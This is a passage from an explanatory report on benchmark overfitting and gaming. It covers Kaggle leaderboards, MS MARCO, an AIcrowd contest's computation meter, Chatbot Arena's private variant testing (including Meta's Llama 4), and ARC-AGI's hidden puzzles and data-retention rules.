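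They first plotted the private score of every submission against its public score. If teams had been tuning their models to the public items, later submissions would have kept improving only on the public score. In 33 of the 34 contests, the two scores rose together and stayed nearly equal. The exception was a robotics contest whose organisers had not divided the items at random.

The best public entries are the most likely to be overfitted, so Roelofs and colleagues next looked at the top 10 percent alone. In the contest run by the insurer Allstate, which had 24,532 submissions, these entries had an accuracy of around 55 percent and scored about one percentage point higher in public than in private. In a speech-recognition contest with 24,263 submissions and only 3,171 public items, they scored slightly higher in private. One attacker making that many submissions to a yes-or-no test with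 the same number of public items could have reached about 94 percent by the random-label attack. The contest's actual submissions came from many teams that were trying to recognise speech.

In the third comparison, the differences were often larger than a random split would produce. They were least consistent with chance among the top entries and most consistent with chance among each team's first submission, as would be expected from overfitting. Part of the reason they exceeded chance may be that many entrants used the same software and made the same errors, which the calculation did not allow for. Also, on a test with 200,000 items, even a negligible difference is statistically significant. The evidence therefore suggests mild overfitting, generally of less than a percentage point.

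Five contests had much larger differences, mostly because of how the organisers had built the tests. Of the four besides the robotics contest, one had about 4,000 items that came from only seven people, one had 90 public items, and two had private parts of 209 and 100 items. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 test items as a reasonable minimum. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), a later survey of the site's data, also found that public and private scores generally move together, though with considerable variation.

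The controls may have kept overfitting low, or entrants may overfit little even without controls. The study has no comparison group to distinguish these explanations, because all 120 contests had a hidden final test. Roelofs and colleagues also question whether limiting the reuse of tests makes machine learning more reliable.

The image benchmarks CIFAR-10 and ImageNet offer a partial comparison. For years, researchers had measured progress on CIFAR-10's published test set and, for ImageNet, mostly on the published validation images, with no limit on attempts and no hidden final test. Benjamin Recht and colleagues rebuilt both benchmarks with new pictures, following the original procedures as closely as they could. They report in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) that accuracy fell but the order of the models stayed almost exactly the same. If tuning models against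 the same images had inflated scores, the newest models should have lost the most accuracy, since researchers had built them after the most tuning. Instead, each point gained on the old images went with more than a point on the new ones. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder.

This makes it doubtful that submission caps were the main reason for the small gaps on Kaggle. Ordinary working habits may explain more. Blum and Hardt note that a researcher who uses test scores only to check whether the latest version clearly beats the previous best is in effect following the Ladder. The hidden final test more likely made a difference, at least to the rankings, because it moved Motl's team from first to eighth regardless of how the average entrant worked.

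### What the results leave out for language models

These are historical results about classifiers. For language models, comparing public and private scores can miss contamination. If a model's training data include both parts of a test, both scores rise and the gap between them stays near zero. Training on material that resembles the test has the same effect, because it helps equally on both parts.

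Later work on language models has found problems that the Kaggle studies could not have detected. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports signs of look-alike training and contamination. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports new forms of contamination in frontier reasoning models, even though the ARC Prize competition ranked entries on a private set.

Kaggle's private scores are still useful for testing AI agents. *MLE-bench* (2024), OpenAI's test of how well agents do machine-learning engineering, gives them past Kaggle competitions and awards medals by comparing their work with the human entries. It uses the private leaderboard because submissions sometimes overfitted the public one. This keeps inflated human scores out of the comparison, but because the competitions are over, an agent's training data may include discussions of how people won them.

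### MS MARCO and its public log

MS MARCO is a group of datasets for research on search engines. Its leaderboards rank systems by how well they find the passage or document that answers a query. Craswell, Mitra and colleagues (2021), in *MS MARCO*, report that each group may submit at most two runs a month, and that at most one of these may be a small change from earlier work, such as a new random seed. The organisers publish every submission, so anyone can count how often a group has tried.

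On the document leaderboard, the three institutions with the most submissions had made 12, 11 and seven. The top run came from an institution that had made only two, which is good evidence that it did not reach first place through repeated submission. Outsiders could not have known this without the log.

The organisers also had every system answer 45 private queries that did not count towards the public score. When they resampled the 5,793 public queries, the top run came first in 91 percent of trials. On the private queries, its average position was third or fourth depending on the scoring rule, and fifth or sixth when professional assessors had judged the answers in more detail. Craswell and colleagues argue that a run that led only through overfitting would not have stayed in the top five of forty. The drop could reflect some overfitting, but 45 queries are too few to tell. Some rival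 systems may also have trained on the assessors' earlier judgements, which would have helped them in the comparison based on the assessors' more detailed judgements.

The log lists attempts by group, but groups learn from one another. They read which methods did well, share code and submit slight variations on the same approach, until one of them gets lucky. They can also combine approaches that have already scored well on the leaderboard. Craswell and colleagues call this cross-group overfitting. On average, the luckier of two equally good runs exceeds its true score by about 0.6 standard deviations, and the luckiest of forty by about 2.2. The true figure is lower than 2.2 because the runs shared many errors and differed in quality. Still, a reader who sees that the leader made two submissions and corrects only for those two will correct too little.

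Even so, a finished test collection that researchers can download is worse, because they can try as many versions as they like and publish only the successes, and nobody has a record of the failures. Craswell and colleagues think the best protection is a yearly evaluation with new queries and a single submission.

### Entries that recognised the public items

In 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC, unrelated to the ARC-AGI puzzles) ran a contest with the platform AIcrowd. Entrants wrote programs that estimate the behaviour of randomly generated neural networks within a fixed budget of computation. In the first phase, the leaderboard used 50 public networks as test items, AIcrowd kept another 50 private, and each team could submit 50 times a day.

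In *Phase 1 final evaluation question*, a participant (marius_binner, 2026) described a suspicious entry that used exactly the same amount of computation on every private network but varying amounts on the public ones. This was very unlikely to be chance. Presumably the program recognised the public networks and treated them differently. The participant asked whether the rules allowed this.

AIcrowd acknowledged in its *Phase 1 update* (2026) that some submissions were clearly overfitting the public networks, "including their IDs and names", but said this would not help anyone win, because only results on newly generated networks would decide the prizes. Each team could nominate two submissions for that final test. Random networks take almost no effort to generate, so the organisers could produce enough of them to separate close competitors, whereas MS MARCO's organisers need people to judge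 the answers to every new query.

Fresh items did not prevent another kind of gaming. The score depended on how much computation a program used, and many entrants found ways to make the meter undercount it. The meter counted a 64-bit operation the same as a 32-bit one, so they packed two small numbers into one large one and got two results from one operation. It did not count copying data, so they computed large tables in advance and looked up the answers. Some ran work outside the meter on several processor cores, where AIcrowd counted elapsed time at about the rate of a single core. These methods work on any network, including ones the entrant has not seen.

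AIcrowd changed how it counted operations, regraded the affected entries and restricted participants' code to one core. One participant replied that unmetered work was still undercounted, because each second counted as 100 billion operations while a modern core could perform 150 to 200 billion. For the second phase, AIcrowd banned all unmetered computation and cut the daily submission limit from 50 to 10 (*Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, 2026).

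It is hard to say whether this was displacement. Some entrants exploited the meter while others were still tuning to the public networks, and AIcrowd did not measure whether anyone switched from tuning to exploiting the meter. A flaw in the meter would have been worth exploiting whichever test items were used.

### Why little gaming moved elsewhere

Kaggle and AIcrowd had an advantage over most test organisers because they decided what a score was worth. In the earlier illustration, an organiser who penalises one kind of gaming pushes some of the effort into another kind that is still rewarded. Kaggle comes closer to Holmstrom and Milgrom's alternative of weakening the reward. It doesn't reward the public score, so a team gains little by overfitting the public items. If the submission cap makes overfitting harder, the team has no reason to look for another way to do it.

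The other channels for gaming were also mostly closed. Teams could not run private trials on the deciding test, because Kaggle held the answers and ran the test itself. They could try any number of versions on their own validation data, but this would raise their private score only if it produced a better model. Selective reporting was difficult because Kaggle published every team's final rank, so a team that led the public leaderboard but finished eighth could not hide its final result. Training on similar items was intended, since the organisers supplied training data from the same source as the test.

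A team can still gain from a high public score. Chaibub Neto and colleagues mention that a team might inflate it to discourage rivals from finishing. A team might also use the scores to work out the hidden public answers and add those items to its training data. That could improve its model and raise its private score, using data that honest competitors did not have. The private part also has to stay fresh to protect against gaming, and repeated scoring on ARC-AGI's private set weakened that protection.

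Extra accounts also remain useful because each one adds final entries. Suppose a private test has 8,400 items and all entries are equally good, with 70 percent accuracy, so that chance moves a score by about half a point. If their errors were independent, the better of two final entries would gain about 0.3 points by luck, and the best of 60 entries from thirty accounts, which is how many accounts Baidu used, would gain about 1.2 points. If the entries were nearly identical, with a correlation of 0.9, the gains would be about 0.1 and 0.4 points. The leaders of a Kaggle contest are often separated by less than that. In the Photo Quality contest, Blum and Hardt could statistically distinguish the first of the top 10 public entries from only two of the other nine.

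## Chatbot Arena: many private trials, one published score

Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on visitors' votes, lets developers test many unreleased versions of a model and publishes scores only for the versions they release. Kaggle, by contrast, publishes every team's final rank. Chatbot Arena's operator logs every trial, but readers of the leaderboard cannot see how many there were. These trials break no rule, unlike Baidu's extra submissions to ImageNet.

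### Votes, ratings and code names

The research group LMSYS launched Chatbot Arena in 2023. The operator later renamed itself LMArena and is now called Arena. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes how a vote works. A visitor writes a prompt and gets answers from two models, shown side by side as A and B. The visitor can continue the conversation before voting for A, B, a tie or "both are bad". The site picks the models and hides their names until after the vote, so that a model's reputation cannot sway the visitor.

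Beating a strong model should count for more than beating a weak one, so the operator does not simply count wins. It uses the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each AI model a rating R and assumes that A beats B with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

The operator then finds the ratings that make the actual votes most likely. A lead of 10 points means winning 51.4 percent of votes, and a lead of 50 points means winning 57 percent. The leading models are close together. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) reported that the top model had a win rate of 58 percent against the 20th. That is a gap of about 56 points, or three points per place, so a model whose rating is 10 points too high by luck can move up three places.

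Unreleased models take part in ordinary battles under code names. Once a model has enough votes, LMArena privately tells the developer its rating and removes the model from the site. LMArena states in its FAQ that some developers test more variants than others, and that a model's score joins the public leaderboard only if the developer releases the model.

### Tracing the private variants

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, tried to count these trials from outside. They disclose that several of them worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. They combined records of about 2 million battles and studied 243 public models from 42 developers. The operator removes private battles from the data it releases, so the researchers also crawled the site from January to March 2025 and collected 5,864 battles, using a script that asked each model what it was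 and who had trained it.

They used this method to trace 27 private variants on the main leaderboard to Meta, all in the run-up to the release of Llama 4. Meta had another 16 on a separate leaderboard for models that interpret images. Google had 10 private variants, Amazon had seven, and academic laboratories had none. The method did not identify the origin of 14 models.

Asking a model who made it is an unreliable way to identify it. Several of LMArena's own experimental systems identified themselves as ChatGPT, and the researchers had to reassign them by hand. Seven of the 27 variants traced to Meta identified themselves no more than four times each. Meta also publishes the weights of its Llama models, so a model that another company builds on Llama may identify itself as Meta's. The count could also be too low, because the crawl covered only three months and could have missed variants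 that appeared in few battles. LMArena's reply to the paper did not dispute the count of 27.

### What choosing the best of 27 is worth

In March 2025, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B without telling the operator they were the same. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models ranked between them. The confidence intervals were about ±21 points.

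We can use these intervals to estimate the gain from testing 27 equally good variants and publishing only the best score. If they are the usual 95 percent intervals, the standard deviation is 21 divided by 1.96, or about 10.7 points. The best of 27 scores would exceed that variant's true score by about two standard deviations on average, or about 21 points. At the spacing that Hays and colleagues reported, that would move a model up about seven places near the top. Shared errors reduced this benefit on ImageNet, but on the Arena each variant gets its own visitors and prompts, so the errors are much closer to independent.

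This excess shrinks when the operator measures the released model again. The winner came first partly because some visitors happened to prefer its answers, and that luck does not carry over to new votes. A rating from new votes alone would be unbiased. If the operator pools old and new votes, the remaining excess is proportional to the old votes' share of the total.

According to the appendix to *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a rating after n votes has a standard deviation of about 347/√n points, assuming evenly matched opponents. The table applies this formula to the best of 27 equally good variants.

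| Votes per variant before release | Excess at release | After 2,000 fresh votes | After 10,000 fresh votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 22 points | 7 | 2 |
| 2,000 | 16 points | 8 | 3 |
| 3,000 | 13 points | 8 | 3 |

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) estimates a larger gain from 27 variants, between 32 and 56 points depending on how the votes are processed. Those figures come from resampling a total of only 4,676 matches. A typical new model launches on the live leaderboard with 3,464 votes of its own, so its rating is much more precise.

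Real variants also differ in quality. In the main simulation by Singh and colleagues, the best of 20 variants scored about 50 points above the average one. (A summary box in the same paper gives 100 points for 10 variants, which would require the variants to differ far more.) The 50-point gain implies that the variants' scores have a standard deviation of about 27 points. With 3,000 votes per variant, random variation in the votes contributes a standard deviation of only 6.3 points. On those assumptions, about 3 of the 50 points are luck, and the other 47 come from choosing a model that visitors prefer.

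Singh and colleagues also submitted two versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, both of which had done well in Cohere's internal tests. They scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. Based on the confidence intervals, the scores of two equally good models would differ by that much only about 3 percent of the time, so visitors probably preferred one version to the other. A company allowed to submit only one version might have picked the lower-scoring one.

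### Battle data as training data

Private testing also gives a developer data. Each battle sends the visitor's prompt to both models, and a company that runs its model on its own servers receives every prompt sent to that model. If another firm hosted the model, the developer had to rely on public data or ask the Arena's operator for up to 20 percent of the model's battles.

Singh and colleagues used the number of battles each company's models played to estimate its share of the data. They estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4 percent of all the data and Google 19.2 percent, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, had together received 29.7 percent and another 41 fully open-source models 8.9 percent. These are estimates of the data available to each developer, and nobody outside the companies knows how much of it they trained on.

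One reason for the imbalance is that each extra variant brings in more prompts. When Cohere ran three variants instead of one, its share of prompts rose from 5.9 to 19.4 percent. Another reason is that the site showed some models far more often than others. Google and OpenAI models appeared in up to 34 percent of a day's battles, compared with at most about 3 percent for models from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI. Each figure is a company's highest on any day, usually from a sample of about 150 battles, so luck has inflated it, but not enough to produce a tenfold difference. LMArena's *Two Year Celebration* explains that the site favoured the best models because visitors wanted to use them, and new ones because they needed votes.

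Singh and colleagues tested whether such data helps by training three copies of a Cohere model that differed only in how much of their training mix came from Arena conversations. They ran the copies on ArenaHard, which consists of 500 difficult prompts taken from the Arena, and OpenAI's GPT-4o judged the answers against those of a small Llama model. They also tested the copies on MMLU, the multiple-choice test mentioned earlier.

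| Arena data in the training mix | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose by 112 percent, while MMLU accuracy fell slightly. The researchers concluded that the gains were highly specific to the Arena. The MMLU result supports only part of that conclusion. Nobody would expect practice at open-ended conversation to improve answers to multiple-choice questions about law or chemistry, so the two scores could diverge even if the model had become a better assistant. Prompts from a different chat service would have been a fairer test.

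New prompts on the Arena often repeat or resemble old ones, so training on past prompts helps a developer's model prepare for future ones. Of the prompts that Cohere's models received in December 2024, 7.3 percent appeared again word for word in January 2025, or 9 percent counting close paraphrases.

Open models were also more likely to stop appearing in the battles. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 public models had almost stopped appearing by spring 2025, although the operator listed only 47 as retired. This can distort ratings because the mix of prompts keeps changing. Non-English prompts grew from 23.9 to 43.5 percent between April 2023 and January 2025, and a model retired before such a shift keeps a rating based on the old mix. In a simulation with four models and two kinds of task, retiring one model halfway through changed the final order of all four.

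### The operator's reply

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* answers the main charges one by one. It objects that the identical copies in the experiment had overlapping confidence intervals, so the difference between their scores was ordinary noise. That is correct, since two equally good models would differ by 17 points or more about a quarter of the time. However, the objection does not answer the criticism, because a developer who chooses the best of many variants is exploiting this kind of noise.

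Confidence intervals protect readers only if they affect the ranking. When Singh and colleagues wrote their paper, Arena took the intervals into account when ranking models, so models that the votes could not separate could share a rank. By March 2026 it no longer allowed ties, according to Hays and colleagues, although it still published the intervals.

LMArena had a stronger case about the size of the effect. It pointed out that the simulated gains depended on how much the variants differed, which the researchers had assumed without using Arena data. Its own analysis put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each. The formula used above gives 14 points for 50 equally good variants, so the two estimates of the gain from luck roughly agree. The claimed 100 points is too high as an estimate of false gain. LMArena also said that the bias "quickly goes to zero" as new votes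 arrive, but if old and new votes count equally, half of it remains when the model has doubled its votes.

LMArena argues that any larger boost must come from a better model, and that a good benchmark should help developers find their best one. The simulation supports the first claim, since most of the advantage there came from real differences between variants, but these were differences in how much Arena visitors liked them. Publishing only the best variant also makes comparisons between companies unfair. If one company publishes the best of 27 variants and another publishes its only attempt, the first can rank higher even if its models are worse on average.

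LMArena denied favouring large companies. It said any developer could test as many variants as the site had room for, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in the first months of 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. It also rejected the charge that it had an "unstated policy", saying its rules on unreleased models had been public since March 2024. Those rules (LMSYS, 2024) did include a section on evaluating unreleased models, but LMArena promised in the same reply that a future version would "explicitly state" that everyone could test multiple variants, which suggests that the existing version did not. Cohere's researchers say they learned of the practice only when they questioned the operator in November 2024, and developers who did not know about it could not take advantage of it.

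The dispute over data shares was mostly about definitions. LMArena said that open models accounted for 40.9 percent of the leaderboard's battles, and that the researchers' figure of 8.8 percent left out models such as Llama. The 8.8 percent covered only fully open-source models. Adding the researchers' separate estimate for open-weight models gives 38.6 percent, close to LMArena's number. LMArena also objected that the 112 percent gain from training was measured on ArenaHard, a fixed set of prompts scored by an AI judge instead of human voters. The researchers noted that ArenaHard scores have a 98.6 percent correlation with Arena rankings. But that correlation holds across existing models, so a model trained specifically on Arena prompts might not gain as much with human voters.

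The reply did not resolve the problem of hidden trials. In *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) was disappointed that the operator defended publishing only the released model's score without addressing how companies choose which model to release. He asked for a footnote beside each leading model giving the number of variants its developer had tested and their scores. Readers could then judge whether a company had one lucky variant or a whole family that did well.

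Without it, they can only ask how many hidden variants a lead could withstand. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) calculate the largest number of variants for which the lead would still be statistically convincing. The answer depends on how strongly the variants' scores are correlated, which outsiders cannot observe, so the method gives a curve showing the answer for each assumed correlation. In their examples, 27 correlated variants require the same margin as between 5 and 19 independent ones.

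They applied the method to the Open LLM Leaderboard, a separate site that scores models on fixed sets of questions. Even assuming nobody had tested hidden variants, only three of the 394 gaps between neighbouring models were convincing. One of those three would stop being convincing if the developer had tried three or more variants. Hidden selection therefore matters most for the few leads that would otherwise be convincing, because most of the others are too small to be meaningful.

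### The Llama 4 version that Meta did not release

Meta's Llama 4 launch in April 2025 showed a different weakness, because the model scored on the Arena was not the one that people could download. Meta's announcement, which Willison reproduced, said that an "experimental chat version" of its Maverick model had scored 1417. The conference version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* describes an unnamed company testing 27 private variants before making one public in second place. According to heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, Meta had optimised the experimental Maverick for conversation. heise added that the operator's rules did not specifically forbid customised versions, and that Meta had labelled the model "experimental" on the leaderboard.

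In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the operator said that Meta's interpretation of the policy "did not match what we expect from model providers" and that Meta should have made the customisation clearer. The operator published more than 2,000 of the model's battles and added the downloadable version to the site. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reported that the downloadable version ranked 32nd by 12 April, but cautioned that differences in score were often marginal.

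Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit". According to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, he said the team had used different models for different benchmarks. This is selective reporting, made worse because readers took the scores to describe a single model.

Luck in picking the best of 27 private trials probably explains only a small part of the 30-place fall. The experimental version was a different model, trained to please people in conversation, and visitors may well have preferred it. Willison mentions that Arena voters tend to favour bulleted lists and answers of a certain length. New votes correct for luck, but they would not have corrected this score, because new visitors would have kept preferring the same style. Only testing the model that Meta released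 revealed the difference. The private trials may have helped Meta learn what voters liked, but there is no public record of how it used them.

### The rules since 2025

LMArena did make private testing more explicit. Its 2025 *Chatbot Arena Policy* stated that all developers could test multiple variants before release. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that on 18 September 2025, LMArena began labelling a model's score "preliminary" if it had tested the model anonymously before release. The label stays until the model has collected enough fresh votes. This rule is broader than LMArena's original plan, which was to apply the label only when a developer had tested more than 10 models in parallel.

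By April 2026, the operator had also at least partly closed the gap that Meta had used. Under Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), a developer can make a model available on the Arena shortly before its general release and receive a preliminary score, provided it first confirms in writing that the model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the score until it can test the released model. The policy in force in October 2026, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, keeps these conditions and the rule that a developer cannot stop the test of a public model once it has begun.

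Singh and colleagues had made five recommendations, and the operator has fully adopted only one of them.

| Recommendation in 2025 | Arena's policy in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish every variant's score, with no withdrawals | Results of unreleased variants go privately to the developer, who may withdraw a variant during testing |
| Cap private variants, for example at three at a time | Multiple variants allowed, within the site's capacity |
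| Retire equal shares of proprietary, open-weight and open-source models | No quotas |
| Choose pairings that reduce uncertainty about the rankings | Public models usually have equal chances of appearing, with adjustments, and the rating formula compensates for unequal numbers of battles |
| List all retired models | Public list of models retired from battles |

Access to data has changed less. Arena still shares conversations from private tests of models with their developers, to help them improve the models. In 2025, it promised to publish all the votes behind the public leaderboard from July of that year, but its 2026 policies commit it only to releasing a fraction of its data. In July 2025, it also strengthened a filter that keeps only a limited number of votes on the most common prompts and removes about 10 percent of all votes. Developers therefore gain less from preparing answers to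 popular questions, though they can still train on the general style of Arena prompts.

There is some evidence that Arena now revises early scores. Two weeks after adding OpenAI's image model gpt-image-2 in April 2026, it updated the model's score to reflect votes from its full user base. In July, it recalculated the scores of Anthropic's claude-fable-5 on four leaderboards using only votes from 1 July onwards. When it reported these changes, Arena did not say how far the scores had moved or why it had made the second change. The revisions therefore do not show how much selection contributed to early scores.

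The evidence about developers is even weaker, because Arena does not publish the number of variants each company tests, so outsiders cannot tell whether companies have cut back since 2025. The investment-research firm Sacra reports in *Perception of Bias From Paid Campaigns* that Arena has run more than 300 pre-release tests and that the companies it ranks also pay it for private evaluations. This suggests private testing is still a substantial business, but Sacra gives no comparison with earlier years. Arena could provide a better measure by publishing its own records of each model's preliminary score, its score from fresh votes, and the number of variants tested. If private selection still inflates scores, the models chosen from the most variants should show the largest drops between the two scores.

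Developers still have several reasons to keep testing despite the preliminary label. Even with the label, a high score brings publicity on launch day, before the fresh votes arrive. Each test also gives developers conversations to train on and shows them which style visitors prefer, and fresh votes do not remove those advantages. It is unknown whether companies have responded to the label by putting more effort into tuning for Arena voters.

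Publishing every variant would show readers how many trials a developer ran, but developers could still benefit from publicly submitting many near-identical models. Hays and colleagues prove that this can raise a developer's chance of coming first even when every vote follows the Bradley-Terry model. This works because each copy gets its own random set of votes, and companies care mainly about their best result. In simulations based on Arena data, some models rose substantially in the ranking after their developer added one or a few copies.

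Their remedy requires each developer to rank its own models before seeing the vote results. If the votes put two of them in the opposite order, both receive the lower of the two scores. A developer with two identical models must rank one above the other, so a lucky score for the lower one no longer helps. The upper one keeps a lucky score, but it would have had the same chance of getting one without the copy. The remaining benefit from submitting copies shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of votes per pair of models. Unlike a cap on submissions, this method does not require the operator to decide which models are copies of each other.

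## ARC-AGI: hidden test items and training on similar ones

ARC-AGI is a series of puzzle tests meant to be impossible to prepare for. The non-profit ARC Prize Foundation runs it and uses secret puzzles for the official scores. However, the foundation usually tests a company's model by sending those puzzles to the company's servers, so some developers receive puzzles they are not supposed to see. Even without the secret puzzles, developers can raise their scores by training on similar ones.

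### The puzzles and who can see them

Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-1 (2019) and ARC-AGI-2 (2025) shows a few pairs of coloured grids. In every pair, the same unstated rule turns the first grid into the second, for example by reflecting a shape or completing a pattern. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Grids have up to 30 rows and 30 columns, with ten possible colours, and an answer counts only if every cell is right. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) reports that two people solved 97 and 98 percent of the original private puzzles. Every puzzle follows a different rule, so remembering old puzzles should not help with new ones.

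The puzzles come in three tiers.

| Tier | Main use | Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Research and practice | Anyone can download the puzzles |
| Semi-private | Official scores for companies' models | Companies' servers receive the puzzles |
| Private | Final scores in the prize competition | A few trusted parties have access |

The private tier is the safest because competition entries run on Kaggle's machines without internet access. Companies do not hand over their models to run this way, so ARC Prize tests them on the semi-private puzzles. Each of the two hidden tiers has 100 puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 and 120 in ARC-AGI-2.

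### The rules for testing companies' models

ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* requires every company to agree to zero data retention, so that it keeps no copy of the puzzles its model receives. ARC Prize also switches off web search during tests, because a search could leak a puzzle onto the web. It concedes that limited leakage is still possible. As a second defence, it releases a new version of ARC-AGI about once a year, so that the scores people care about come from puzzles that have had little exposure.

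Other rules limit what a company can gain from being tested. ARC Prize tells companies not to use its tests as a development tool or expect repeated rounds of feedback. It runs each evaluation once, so a company cannot pick the best of several runs. It publishes results within 30 days of a model's public release, or within 30 days of the test if the model is already out, and sponsors cannot delay this. AI companies are among its donors, but it gives them no access to the hidden puzzles. If it finds that someone has targeted those puzzles, it can remove the results and ban the offender.

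The publication rule has a gap similar to the one on Chatbot Arena. It sets no deadline for publishing the results of a model that is never released, so a company could in principle have several versions tested and release only one. ARC Prize's refusal to serve as a development tool should discourage this, but the policy specifies no limit on how many unreleased versions a company may submit.

A commercial model provider must also earn more than $10 million a month to qualify for the official leaderboard. ARC Prize reasons that a company with that many paying customers has to build models that work well on more than one benchmark. This may be true, but such a company also has more to gain from a high score at launch.

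### Ten thousand scores on the same 100 puzzles

In an ordinary Kaggle contest, the main protection is that the final ranking uses different test items from the live leaderboard. ARC-AGI competitions lacked this protection until 2025. Four competitions between 2020 and 2024 used the same 100 private puzzles for both. Chollet and colleagues estimated that participants had received about 10,000 scores by the end of that period, each of which could reveal a little about the hidden puzzles.

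The leak was probably slower than in the coin-flip attacks on Kaggle, because a random guess at a whole grid is almost never right, so an attacker can't learn answers by combining guesses. A team could still see which changes to its program solved one more puzzle and keep them. This matters when margins are small, as in 2024, when the two best private scores were 55.5 and 53.5 percent, a gap of two puzzles. The standard error of a score near 50 percent on 100 puzzles is five points.

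A second leaderboard, which used the semi-private puzzles, provides weak evidence that the repeated scoring inflated results only a little. Its best score in 2024 was 53.6 percent, close to the best scores on the private puzzles. If 10,000 scores had greatly inflated results on the private puzzles, the best private scores should have been well ahead. But entrants on the second leaderboard could use about 1,000 times as much computing power, which may have made up the difference.

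For the 2025 competition, the organisers adopted Kaggle's usual design. They used the 120 semi-private puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 for the live leaderboard and kept the 120 private ones for final scoring. Teams made 15,154 entries, according to Chollet and colleagues' report on that year, but could not use the private scores that decided the final ranking to guide their work. This moved the exposure from the private puzzles to the semi-private ones, which were also being sent to companies' servers.

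### Claude Fable 5 and the 30-day record

In June 2026, the zero-retention rule kept a leading model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, off the leaderboard. Anthropic released the model on 9 June under terms that have it keep data for 30 days, even for customers who previously had zero data retention. It then deletes the data automatically unless its safety systems have flagged it or the law requires otherwise. Anthropic records all staff access to the data in a log that reviewers cannot alter.

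ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests on those terms. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, it would not submit its hidden puzzles under the retention requirement. The foundation said it would post results if it could test the model without handing over the questions.

A company can store a puzzle for 30 days without training on it, and Anthropic's log would have recorded anyone who looked. ARC Prize cannot inspect a company's servers, so it also has to trust a company that promises zero retention. But if the company keeps that promise, nothing remains for anyone to misuse later. Two kinds of monitoring conflicted here, because Anthropic wanted records for reviewing how people used its model and ARC Prize wanted none kept, so that nobody could reuse its test.

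Anthropic later relaxed its terms by offering eligible customers a temporary zero-retention option for Fable 5 and its successors, Fable 5.1 and 5.2. ARC Prize's *Results* now lists Fable 5 at 98.5 percent on ARC-AGI-1 and 89.2 percent on ARC-AGI-2. The entry gives only the model's release date, so it does not show when ARC Prize ran the tests or whether ARC Prize used the new option. The rule held at first, which left readers without a verified score for a leading model.

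### Comparing public and hidden scores

ARC Prize also looks for overfitting by comparing each system's scores on the public and semi-private puzzles, much as Roelofs and colleagues did on Kaggle. Chollet and colleagues published both scores for seven systems in 2024.

| System | Public | Semi-private | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akyürek and colleagues | 62.8% | 47.5% | 15.3 |
| Jeremy Berman | 58.5% | 53.6% | 4.9 |
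| Ryan Greenblatt | 42% | 43% | −1 |
| OpenAI o1-preview | 21% | 18% | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21% | 14% | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 9% | 5% | 4 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 8% | 4.5% | 3.5 |

They said they would consider a score overfitted if the difference exceeded 10 points. By that rule the first system was overfitted, yet it kept its place on the leaderboard. The other six differences average 3.6 points, which may mean that the public puzzles are easier. Allowing for that, the first system still has an unexplained difference of almost 12 points, about twice the standard error, which is moderate evidence of overfitting. The rule also misses problems at low scores. GPT-4o scored 9 percent on the public puzzles and lost nearly half of that on the hidden ones, but a score of 9 percent cannot fall by more than 10 points.

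Most researchers don't publish both scores. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026), a survey, reports that 13 of 66 papers did, though one of its figure captions gives 11 of 82. Where both scores were available, the semi-private score averaged 10.8 points lower on ARC-AGI-1 and 2.0 points lower on ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize matched the difficulty of the ARC-AGI-2 tiers more closely, so unequal difficulty may account for much of the ARC-AGI-1 gap. The papers that give both scores may also be unrepresentative, because researchers with a large gap have a reason to leave one score out.

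ARC Prize now accepts a new score from an open-source system it selects for verification only if the system's public and semi-private results differ by no more than 10 points on ARC-AGI-1, 3 on ARC-AGI-2 and 15 on ARC-AGI-3.

The ARC-AGI-2 limit is strict for such a small test. Suppose a system can solve half of all such puzzles. If the puzzles are independent draws, its score on 120 of them has a standard error of about 4.6 points, so it would differ from the system's true level by more than 3 points about half the time, even without overfitting. Matching the difficulty of the two sets reduces this error but cannot remove it, because systems differ in which puzzles they can solve. The ARC-AGI-3 limit is too loose for low-scoring systems, since no system that scores below 15 percent on both sets can fail it.

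For companies' models, ARC Prize tracks the difference between public and semi-private scores over time, and treats a narrowing as a possible sign that the semi-private puzzles have leaked. But the difference also narrows when models become very good, so the check is of little use near the maximum score. Ten entries on ARC Prize's list score exactly 98.5 percent on the semi-private puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, so their public scores can be at most 1.5 points higher.

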